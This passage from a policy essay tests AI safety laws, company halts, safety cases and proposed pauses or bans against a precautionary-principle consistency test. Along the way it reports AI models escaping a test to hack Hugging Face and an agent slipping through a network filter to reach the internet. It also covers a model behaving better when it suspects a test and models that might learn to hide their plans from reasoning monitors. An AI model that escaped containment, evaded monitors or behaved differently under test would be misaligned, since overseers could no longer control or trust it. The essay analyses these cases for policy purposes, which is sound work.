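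This is a far lower threshold than the deaths of many millions of people. It brings more threats within the law, but also more counter-risks within Steel's consistency test. Suppose a rule delays an AI model that helps doctors recognise strokes, and 60 patients die who would otherwise have lived. Although there are more than 50 deaths, they would not meet the definition, because they would happen in many hospitals and not in a single incident.

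The single-incident limit is reasonable in a law about disasters, but it is suspect as a condition in the consistency test because the deaths that a delay causes are nearly always scattered. A fairer test would count 50 deaths wherever they happened. Most of the measures in these laws would still pass, because they delay very little.

### Safety frameworks

California requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

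The most serious counter-risk is that a published framework might show thieves how a company guards its models, or show terrorists which dangerous tasks a model does well. A stolen model could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe. SB 53 lets companies redact details for security reasons, so the measure passes the consistency test. The redactions also make the measure less useful, just as Anthropic's redactions prevented outsiders from checking METR's estimates.

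The cost of complying is probably low. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies were already doing, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. But if companies were already doing these things, the law also adds little safety. Its main effect is to stop a company from quietly dropping its commitments when a competitor gets ahead.

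That effect depends on enforcement. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one for loss of control. The possible fines are small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even a company at the minimum annual revenue for a "large" developer, $500 million, takes in about $1.4 million a day.

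A critic of the California bill predicted in *More on SB 53* that it would produce "box‑checking governance, not better safety practices". This is mostly a complaint about adequacy, but it also suggests a counter-risk, which is that employees may stop putting warnings in writing if they fear a lawyer will use them against the company. The critic proposed keeping summaries of internal reports out of private lawsuits while still letting regulators see them, which would narrow the measure in line with the consistency test.

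Companies write their own frameworks, so a company can comply fully with a weak one. California may change this. In November 2026, its governor announced next steps on mandatory safety standards (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

### Incident reports

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority (Mayer Brown, 2025). New York allows 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) calls a marked departure from the California law.

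Incident reports take staff time, and a hurried one may contain mistakes. Neither problem is nearly as serious as 50 deaths, so incident reporting passes the consistency test more easily than any other measure in these laws.

An incident in July 2026 showed how little the reports might cover. OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. People worried about loss of control would most want to study this sort of event, but SB 53 did not cover it, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Several of the law's categories, including model theft and loss of control, apply only if someone is killed or injured as a result. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but not in a test designed to draw out that behaviour.

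A shorter reporting deadline does not help if nobody has to report the incident. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because crashes are rare and each one kills many people. If a law excludes AI near misses, regulators have to wait for actual harm, which is the kind of delay Steel's meta-precautionary principle is meant to prevent.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 53, called the narrowing of the law a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but has since asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Including near misses would add little to the burden of the present rule. The European Union's AI Act did cover the Hugging Face attack, but Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it may not cover future attacks.

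### Whistleblowers and auditors

California and Illinois protect employees who report violations of the law or serious dangers to the public. An employee might reveal technical details that help somebody misuse a model, but confidential channels make this unlikely. These protections impose almost no burden when there is nothing to report. They are also among the few measures that can expose what a company has redacted or left out. They can't expose a danger that nobody inside the company has noticed, such as a model with unintended goals that has passed every test.

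Illinois goes further by requiring frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028, to check that they comply with the law. Cooley (2026), another law firm, describes this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their procedures work.

Auditors who can see a company's secrets give thieves another target, so the consistency test favours strict limits on what auditors may copy or take away. A clean audit could also make people overconfident. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework may correctly report full compliance even if the framework ignores the most serious danger. A clean audit would add to the risk of catastrophe only if it led the company or the government to relax another safeguard. They can avoid this mistake by treating the audit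 as evidence of compliance, not of safety.

An audit costs more than a report. If an audit cost $5 million a year, a company just above the revenue threshold would spend 1% of its revenue on it. That seems modest for a threat of this size, provided the auditors find things that regulators would otherwise miss.

The audits' start date is harder to defend. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, 18 months before the audit rules take effect. If the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic continues, models could improve as much in those 18 months as they once did in three years. Auditors need time to hire and train staff, but the state could have required a smaller first audit in 2027.

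### Testing before release

California requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model before releasing it, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers choose which tests to run. The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models go further and require developers to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour.

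Unlike the other measures, testing carries the counter-risk that the test itself can go wrong. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began in a test. But a model that can break out of a test could probably also do harm after release, when many more people would be using it. Testing therefore adds danger mainly when developers give a model tools or freedoms it would not otherwise have. Better containment reduces this danger while still allowing the test.

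Delay is the other counter-risk. If a model would save ten lives a week, an eight-week test would lead to 80 deaths that the model would have prevented. Under a harm condition of 50 deaths, the principle would give a reason both for and against the test. Regulators could narrow the measure by letting hospitals use the model under supervision while testing continues. If the harm condition were many millions of deaths, the principle would allow the test unchanged.

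Testing is much less certain to be adequate, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test, as Claude Opus 4 did. Tests before release also come too late for some dangers. The first step towards losing control is AI speeding up AI research, and companies can use a model for this research long before they sell it. Ziosi and colleagues list automated AI research among the challenges that California still has to address. A rule about internal use would address this threat better than one about release.

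### Choosing models by training compute

All these measures require deciding which models to cover. Legislators have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Law | Training compute | Other criteria |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for most duties |
| RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the duty to publish safety protocols |
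| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | The Commission can add models on other grounds, and developers can argue for an exemption |

Illinois's law is largely similar to those of the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Compute is a practical measure because a company can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models, so a high compute threshold used to separate the leading companies from everyone else.

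SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations no longer reliably identifies frontier models. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of them had advanced the frontier of what AI can do. SB 53 also counts the computing used for later fine-tuning, but Anthropic's figure includes later training too, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

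Some of Anthropic's models may still be above the threshold, and one is enough to make the company a frontier developer under SB 53. But the law requires a published report before release only for frontier models, so Anthropic could legally release a smaller model without one, even if that model was among the most capable in the world. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a law meant to hold companies to good practice should not depend on their goodwill.

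Developers can get more from the same computing in several ways. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) describes distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, and "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of a model for each piece of text. If such advances cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. Lowering the threshold to the EU's figure of 10²⁵ would therefore solve the problem only briefly.

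The threshold also treats similar risks differently. If two equally dangerous models used 0.9 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, the law would cover only the second. Soon after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold, although a US government centre had found them much easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

#### Alternatives to compute

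OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies limit themselves by *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Such a limit would account for better algorithms, which lower the loss, but would miss improvements from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's article. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149.

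Kaplan warns that limiting loss alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. This is a counter-risk in Steel's sense, and it is more serious than most because it could worsen the threat the limit is meant to reduce. Anthropic proposes combining tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building new models. Independent evaluators would have access to companies' internal work.

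These tests come after training, so they can't fully replace an early signal. Legislators could use compute or spending to decide which models a company must test, then use the results to decide which duties apply. Different duties could also have different thresholds, which fits LawAI's advice that different AI policies merit different criteria for inclusion. For example, incident reporting could cover many developers because it is cheap, while audits should cover fewer because they are expensive.

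A lower compute threshold would do little harm to small companies in California, because most of the law's duties apply only above $500 million in revenue. The revenue test has a gap too, since a company can build a dangerous model before it earns much. The legislature found that smaller or less advanced models may also come to pose serious risks, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws. But legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The state's technology department will instead recommend changes every year, which the legislature will have to pass, and this process is slow for a threshold that can become outdated in a year or two.

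### The EU AI Act's claim to be proportionate

The EU's AI Act is broader than the state laws, and its drafters said a risk-based approach would keep it proportionate. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes the Act's four levels of risk. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring. Developers of "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education and policing, must manage the risks and pass a conformity assessment before selling them. Systems with limited risk must meet some transparency rules, and the rest face no new requirements.

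The legal scholar Martin Ebers argued in 2024 that parts of the Act are not truly risk-based. He argued that legislators fixed the categories in advance with too little evidence of actual harm, and did not weigh a system's benefits against its risks. For instance, a program that ranks applicants for a village bakery is in the same category as one that a national employer uses on a million people. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but not those that profile people, as hiring programs usually do.

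This criticism carries weight by the Commission's own standard, under which regulators should compare the consequences of acting and not acting. The Commission assessed the costs and benefits of the Act as a whole, but even if the total is favourable, the burden can exceed the benefit in some categories. Efficiency requires regulators to look for cheaper measures in those categories.

Fry makes nearly the opposite complaint. Some AI technologies involve deep uncertainty, meaning nobody can calculate how likely or how bad the outcomes are, so sorting them by risk gives a false impression of knowledge. Both critics can be right about different parts of the Act. Legislators can wait for the evidence Ebers wants when the worst outcome is an unfair rejection letter, but demanding the same evidence when the worst outcome is a catastrophe would make uncertainty a reason for inaction.

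In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems because the technical standards for complying with them were not ready. The rules were due to apply in August 2026, but would instead apply by December 2027 at the latest for most systems and by August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Uncertainty about how to comply with a rule is a better reason for delay than uncertainty about whether the danger is real, because companies would otherwise spend money on the wrong precautions. The proposal left the main duties for general-purpose models in place.

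Estimates of the Act's cost vary widely. In 2021 Benjamin Mueller, then at a Brussels and Washington think tank, put the cost of the draft at €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study replied that he had misread their figures.

### The case against precautionary regulation of AI

Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin made the best-known case against applying the precautionary principle to AI in a 2019 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. They argued that restricting AI because of speculative harms makes it slower to develop, more expensive and less widely used, so the public loses benefits that are much more certain than the harms. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) adds that the risk-management methods regulators developed for earlier kinds of AI don't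 suit chatbots, and argues for application-specific rules instead.

People use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks, and nobody can list the dangers of all of them in advance. A law that tries to will be either vague or very long. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, similarly complained that the first text of the RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Medical regulators, by contrast, already know how to judge a diagnostic program, and they can see the patients it would help.

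The losses from delay could also be very large. If AI would raise output by 1% in a $30 trillion economy, a one-year delay would cost $300 billion. People would not notice most of this loss, because they do not miss medicines or businesses that never existed.

On the same figures, even a two-week delay would cost about $12 billion. But disclosure rules leave existing models available, and companies can write their reports while they test. The revenue thresholds also spare the start-ups that critics worry about most. Differences between the laws add some expense. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork of state rules, but Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice. Where only the deadlines differ, a company can meet the strictest one everywhere.

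Rules for specific applications would not have covered the Hugging Face attack either, because the models were still in testing and had no application to regulate. Loss of control can come from the model itself and from the company's own use of it, so someone has to monitor both before the model has customers. The critics' preference for specific rules is more convincing for a hiring program or a diagnostic tool, where a regulator can see who benefits and who might be harmed.

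## Pauses, limits and bans on AI development under these requirements

OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after one of them got onto the internet during training. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), an AI agent practising a search task was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a program can look up, and reached a public chatbot service.

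OpenAI stopped that training run, then halted all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. It said the halt would last until it had confirmed the repair and tried further to break through its own defences. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed after 11 days.

The main counter-risk of such a halt is that a less careful competitor gains 11 days. Some estimates put China's best models 90 days behind American ones, so the halt used up about an eighth of that lead. Nobody has described how a loss of this size could lead to millions of deaths, so the halt passes the consistency test. A narrower halt would have been less disruptive, but OpenAI's other training runs probably depended on the same filter.

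The halt was adequate for a known gap, but a company can fix only the weaknesses it finds. In August, OpenAI had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It spent that time strengthening its defences and trying to break them, but the agent still got through about a month later.

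### Halts triggered by a warning sign

OpenAI also adopted a rule in August for when to stop. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the training run or test immediately.

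Under this rule, doubt leads to a halt, in keeping with Steel's meta-precautionary principle, but a model could still do a lot in an hour. OpenAI described stricter controls on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises them in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Training now takes place offline, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The automatic stop probably matters more than the 35-second cutoff, because people need much longer than that to notice a problem and agree on what it means.

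These halts are a fairly small burden on the company. The Next Web reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If one false alarm a week stopped a run for four hours, the company would also lose 2.4% of its training time.

A more serious counter-risk is that monitoring could teach models to hide their plans. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that a model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought", does not always reflect the real reasons for its behaviour. If developers penalise a model in training whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, the model may learn to leave its plans out of the text. That would make loss of control more likely, so this risk could meet the same conditions as the original threat. Developers can narrow the measure by using alerts to stop a run but not to train the model. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,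 said the company had designed its training to make such hiding as unlikely as possible.

AI could speed up AI research for months without any model breaking a rule, so a pause triggered only by violations would miss this danger. A government could cover this case with a trigger based on capability, such as the doubling in the pace of progress described in Anthropic's policy. But a company that must stop when it sees a warning sign has a reason not to search thoroughly, so outsiders should do some of the monitoring and check the repairs before work resumes.

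### The pause in cryptography research

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes, has sought a pause in AI research on cryptography. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused this research at the agency's request. One says Anthropic's work has been on hold since October.

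In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) is less certain that every company complied. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that doesn't mention a pause. In it, the companies say they have restricted access to the findings, are not publishing their methods, and are adding safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks.

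Somebody could use such a weakness to read or forge the messages that banks, hospitals and governments depend on. A pause leaves less for spies to steal, and VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials feared theft by China. But a pause also keeps defenders from learning about weaknesses that other countries may find. The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports caution about disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing research.

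The pause could therefore lead to the harm it is meant to prevent, and the evidence on each side is similar in kind, so a version of the principle that recommends the pause also counts against it. Restricting access to the findings fares better under the principle, because it keeps them from thieves while defenders replace the weak encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. A short research pause might help defenders catch up, but that argument weakens the longer the pause lasts.

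Goldwasser's argument does not fully apply to training powerful AI. A weakness in encryption exists whether or not anyone looks for it, so ignorance of it leaves people exposed. But a dangerous AI system does not exist until somebody builds it, so declining to train one leaves no hidden danger unless someone else trains it.

### Proof of safety

The Wingspread statement would put the burden of proof on developers. OpenAI accepted a version of this idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published eight days after its agent reached the internet. The company said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants.

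A safety case sets out the assumptions behind a claim of safety, so people can tell when the claim has failed. OpenAI's case for its September training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The model did reach the internet, which gave the company a reason to stop even though nobody had been hurt. The company could not have learned from a single safety test score which part of its argument had failed.

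Requiring the documents before training continues also closes the gap left by laws that apply only at release.

The delay this would cause depends on the standard of proof. A review lasting a few months would usually pass the consistency test under a harm condition of many millions of deaths, as pre-release testing does. A standard that no developer can meet amounts to a ban, and regulators should test it as one. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

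#### Waiting until the effects are fully understood

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already requires states to regulate the risk of AI causing human extinction, even though no treaty mentions it. They say experts disagree about the size of this risk but generally agree that it is not zero. In their view, the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, under which uncertainty doesn't excuse delay when the harm could be irreversible. They also rely on the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats to their lives.

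Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal content. A more serious problem is that a risk above zero is too weak a trigger for precaution, because regulating AI also carries a risk above zero. Manson's catastrophe principle has this flaw. The argument is much stronger if it requires a plausible mechanism with evidence for some of its steps, which the AI threat has.

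With that repair, the duty resembles a legal version of Steel's meta-precautionary principle, so it doesn't determine whether an audit or a ban is required. The right to life can't determine this alone either, because it also protects patients who might die waiting for a treatment that AI would have discovered.

Druzin and colleagues also say the principle calls for "extreme caution" where the probability of serious harm is unclear. On the strictest reading, AI products would have to stay off the market until their adverse effects were "fully understood". This standard has a precedent in the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982.

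Applied consistently, the standard would also rule out keeping all new AI products off the market. A government that did so would not fully understand the adverse effects, because it could not know which patients would go without treatment, which developers would move abroad or what rival countries would build.

A defender could apply the standard only to products and not to policies, but that would ignore the policies' harms, much as Sandin's repair leaves resistant bacteria out of the decision about antibiotics. The standard would also have excluded many useful things, such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked.

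To make a safety case, a developer only has to understand a model well enough to show that it won't cause a particular catastrophe, not well enough to predict everything it might do. Regulators can require the same kind of evidence about the harms of delay without making all action impossible.

### The case for a general pause or ban

The best-known call for a general pause is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published in March 2023. It called for all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It proposed that companies use the time to agree on shared safety rules, but no pause followed.

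The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, is narrower. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. People could keep using existing AI.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went into more detail in a draft treaty the following month. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that would limit the computing used in training runs and track AI chips. Members would also forbid research that led towards superintelligence or made the limits harder to verify.

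Developers have moved some way towards this position. OpenAI has proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. In September 2026, OpenAI also said it would support compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop.

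The advocates' best argument combines two points. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake, whereas people can still enjoy most of AI's benefits if they arrive later. Each developer also has a reason to continue, even if all of them would prefer to stop together, because one that stops alone falls behind. A rule that covers every developer removes that reason, which no company can do by halting its own work.

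The argument for a pause also depends on researchers using the delay to learn how to detect unintended goals and keep models under control, because time alone doesn't make an AI system safe. But a pause on training might slow this work, since researchers would have no newer models to study.

#### Less careful developers could take the lead

Suppose a careful developer would run a 4% risk of catastrophe if it built superintelligence first, and a careless developer would run an 8% risk. A pause would give careful developers time to lower their risk to 3%, while careless ones would learn nothing from it.

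| Policy | Chance that a careless developer is first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 20% | 4.8% |
| Only careful developers pause | 50% | 5.5% |
| Everyone pauses | 20% | 4.0% |

In this example, a pause by careful developers alone makes their own work safer but everyone less safe. It would help only if the careless developer's chance of being first stayed below 36%. The counter-risk is the same catastrophe that the pause is meant to prevent, brought about in the same way, so any version of the principle that covers the threat is likely to cover the counter-risk too.

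Some evidence suggests that rivals would carry on during a pause. The Next Web reported that when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. OpenAI has said that pausing hurt it competitively. If Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones and Chinese developers kept up their pace during a six-month American pause, they would end it about 90 days ahead.

That estimate is disputable. Developers who learn partly from American models might slow down once there were no new ones to copy, and those who overtook American companies would not necessarily be less careful. But the risk is plausible enough that a long pause in one country fails the consistency test unless there is good evidence that rivals will also stop. An international limit avoids this problem to the extent that it covers those rivals.

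#### Progress could jump when the pause ends

A limit on training can leave companies free to buy chips and improve their methods. Suppose that each year the world's stock of AI chips doubles and better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds. After a two-year pause, a developer using the same share of the world's chips could train a model with 36 times the effective computation of its last one. Without the pause, the increase would have come in smaller steps over those two years, giving people more chances to notice problems.

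This mechanism is about as plausible as the original threat, but governments can do more about it. They could lift the limit in stages and require a new safety case at each stage, as OpenAI's proposal would. They could also limit the number of chips, though this would cost more and affect people who use chips for other purposes. The danger of a jump is therefore a reason to end a pause gradually. It would justify rejecting the pause only if governments were unlikely to keep to the schedule.

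#### People could die waiting for AI's benefits

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, a one-year delay would result in 6 million preventable deaths, and a ten-year delay would result in 60 million. Either number could meet a harm condition of many millions of deaths.

Supporters of a ban can't easily dismiss the estimate as speculation. They believe that superintelligence could defeat every human attempt to stop it, and a system that capable could presumably also discover medicines that people have missed. The claim about medicines has its own weaknesses, since the system might refuse to help and clinical trials would still take time. But anyone who accepts the danger because the mechanism is plausible should accept the benefit for the same reason.

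A version of the principle whose harm condition is only many millions of deaths therefore neither clearly supports nor clearly rules out a long ban. Supporters could raise the harm condition to human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's power to decide its own future. A ten-year delay would then not meet this condition. They would not be choosing the threshold just to get the answer they want, because any threshold between 60 million and 8 billion deaths gives the same result, a far wider range than in the insecticide case.

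If superintelligence could make life enormously better, banning it permanently might itself count as an existential risk under the definition that Druzin and colleagues take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. That definition includes the permanent and drastic destruction of intelligent life's potential for desirable development. The October 2025 statement avoids this problem by setting conditions for ending the ban, provided that scientists and the public could one day meet them.

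Comparing the risks of AI development with the harms of delay lets us estimate how much safety a delay must add to be justified. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. On the figures above, a one-year delay prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. That reduction looks small, but a delay could raise the risk instead if it lets a careless developer take the lead.

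Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is less favourable to delay. He considers the interests of people alive today, all of whom will eventually die without a great medical advance. He compares building superintelligence to having a risky operation for an otherwise fatal illness. In many of his models, even a high chance of catastrophe is worth accepting, and the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

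The two calculations differ mainly in what they count. One counts lives, so a death from extinction equals a death from delay. Bostrom counts the length and quality of lives, so a person who dies just before superintelligence arrives might lose centuries. He also leaves out people who have not yet been born. Including them would favour a longer delay, because extinction would prevent all their lives while a delay would harm them very little. Better forecasts of AI progress would not settle this disagreement about whose interests count.

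#### Enforcement could concentrate power or start a war

To enforce a limit, governments would have to inspect data centres and perhaps stop some research. Oldenburg and Papyshev observe that people who worry most about extinction tend to favour centralised control, with experts in charge and less room for democratic debate. If a government stopped private companies but exempted its own laboratories, it could become the only owner of the most powerful AI. Its leaders might use that AI to stay in power permanently, which would meet the part of the harm condition about humanity losing its power to decide its own future.

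The NSA's recent work is a mild example of how such powers can grow without the public knowing. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of it. Reuters' sources say the NSA is also considering a right to see important code-breaking results first, and that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work.

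Nothing here comes close to permanent rule by a small group. But it is at least as easy to describe how secret control of the strongest models could lead to abuse as it is to describe how an AI could escape. Governments can narrow the measure by not exempting themselves, publishing the reasons for their decisions and giving inspectors from several countries access to the same sites. International inspection would also make national projects harder to hide.

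Enforcing an international ban could lead to war if some states refuse to join. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike. Striking a data centre that belonged to a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war that killed many millions of people. There is better evidence for this danger than for the claim that an AI could defeat all attempts to stop it, because nuclear weapons exist and countries have often retaliated after an attack.

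Like the invasion of Iraq, such a strike fails the consistency test under any harm condition that a war would meet. Its supporters could set the condition at extinction, which a nuclear war might not cause, but they would still have to explain why no milder measure would be enough. Restricting chip sales to countries outside the agreement is much less dangerous, though it would be slower and a determined government might find a way around it.

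### McGinnis's case for going ahead

In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the legal scholar John McGinnis cited several of these counter-risks in arguing that governments should neither prohibit nor heavily regulate AI out of fear that it might destroy humanity. He thought that countries could not reliably verify a worldwide ban, so it would hold back those that kept their promises while less scrupulous ones gained a military advantage. He also expected AI to help people foresee and manage dangers from other new technologies. He concluded that governments should support research into AI that is friendly to humans.

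Pachocki accepts part of this reasoning. He says that people will need powerful AI to protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents, but that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison 2026). The investor Marc Andreessen goes much further than McGinnis. In a manifesto that Oldenburg and Papyshev analyse, he claims that more technology can solve every material problem. If that were true, no precaution against technology could be worthwhile, but the claim gives no reason to expect a solution before the damage is done.

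McGinnis's objection about verification is weaker now than in 2010. The largest training runs need buildings full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and inspectors can look for both. But a limit on computing becomes harder to enforce as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after five years a developer could match a run of 10²⁶ operations with about 4 × 10²³. Inspectors would then have to search for much smaller projects.

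Governments could respond by lowering the limit every year or by restricting research into better methods. Lowering the limit would bring more ordinary users of computing under inspection. Restricting research would require closer surveillance of scientists, which increases the danger of concentrated power. A limit therefore has to become more intrusive the longer it lasts, so McGinnis's argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a verified limit for a few years.

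A limit on capability would not become outdated in this way, but somebody has to define it. OpenAI suggests measuring how well models predict text, together with other tests, and wants the first check to be on how well people can monitor a model. It has not said where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass. A ban on superintelligence has a similar difficulty, because nobody can be certain before training a model whether it will be superintelligent. A cautious regulator would therefore have to stop development some way short of superintelligence.

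McGinnis's alternative, public funding for friendly AI, also needs testing. It could pay for better ways of monitoring models, but some of the same research might make models more capable. Governments could reduce this risk by funding methods of detecting and controlling dangerous behaviour, whether or not AI development is paused.

### How the measures compare

Unless otherwise noted, the threat in this table is that people lose control of AI, with catastrophic results. An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on a disputed estimate.

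| Measure and threat | Main counter-risks | Consistency | Adequacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company halts for days (a model escapes from training) | Rivals gain a few days | Passes | Enough for a known gap | Low |
| A warning sign triggers a halt | Models learn to hide the signs | Passes if developers don't train models on the alerts | Depends on a warning arriving in time* | About 20% more computing for monitored work, plus false alarms |
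| Safety case before training or release | Useful models arrive late | Passes if developers can meet the standard | Depends on how far evidence from tests can be trusted* | Months of delay* |
| No product until its effects are "fully understood" (any adverse effect) | People lose new treatments and developers move abroad | Fails | High if every country obeys | Nearly all the benefits of new AI |
| Long pause in one country | Less careful developers take the lead | Fails if they catch up* | Low if they continue | Lost benefits and a lost lead* |
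| International limit on computing or capability | Progress jumps afterwards; governments gain too much power | Passes with gradual lifting and shared inspection* | Perhaps enough for a few years* | Large if AI's benefits are near* |
| Ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe | Deaths from delay, secret projects and war | Passes only with a very high harm condition and peaceful enforcement* | Depends on detecting secret projects* | Possibly enormous* |

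Efficiency favours the least burdensome adequate measure, so the choice between halts and an international limit depends largely on whether a dangerous system would show warning signs. If models first fail in small, visible ways, as OpenAI's agent did, companies and regulators can stop in time, and a general limit would be far more burdensome than necessary. But halts triggered by warning signs would come too late if a model could conceal its goals until it was able to defeat attempts to stop it.

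Governments can prepare for the worse case without assuming it. They could keep a register of large data centres, train inspectors and agree with other countries on what would trigger a joint pause. These steps would cost little and would not stop anyone from training a model. Negotiating the agreement might take years, so governments that waited for a clear warning before starting would probably finish too late to use it.
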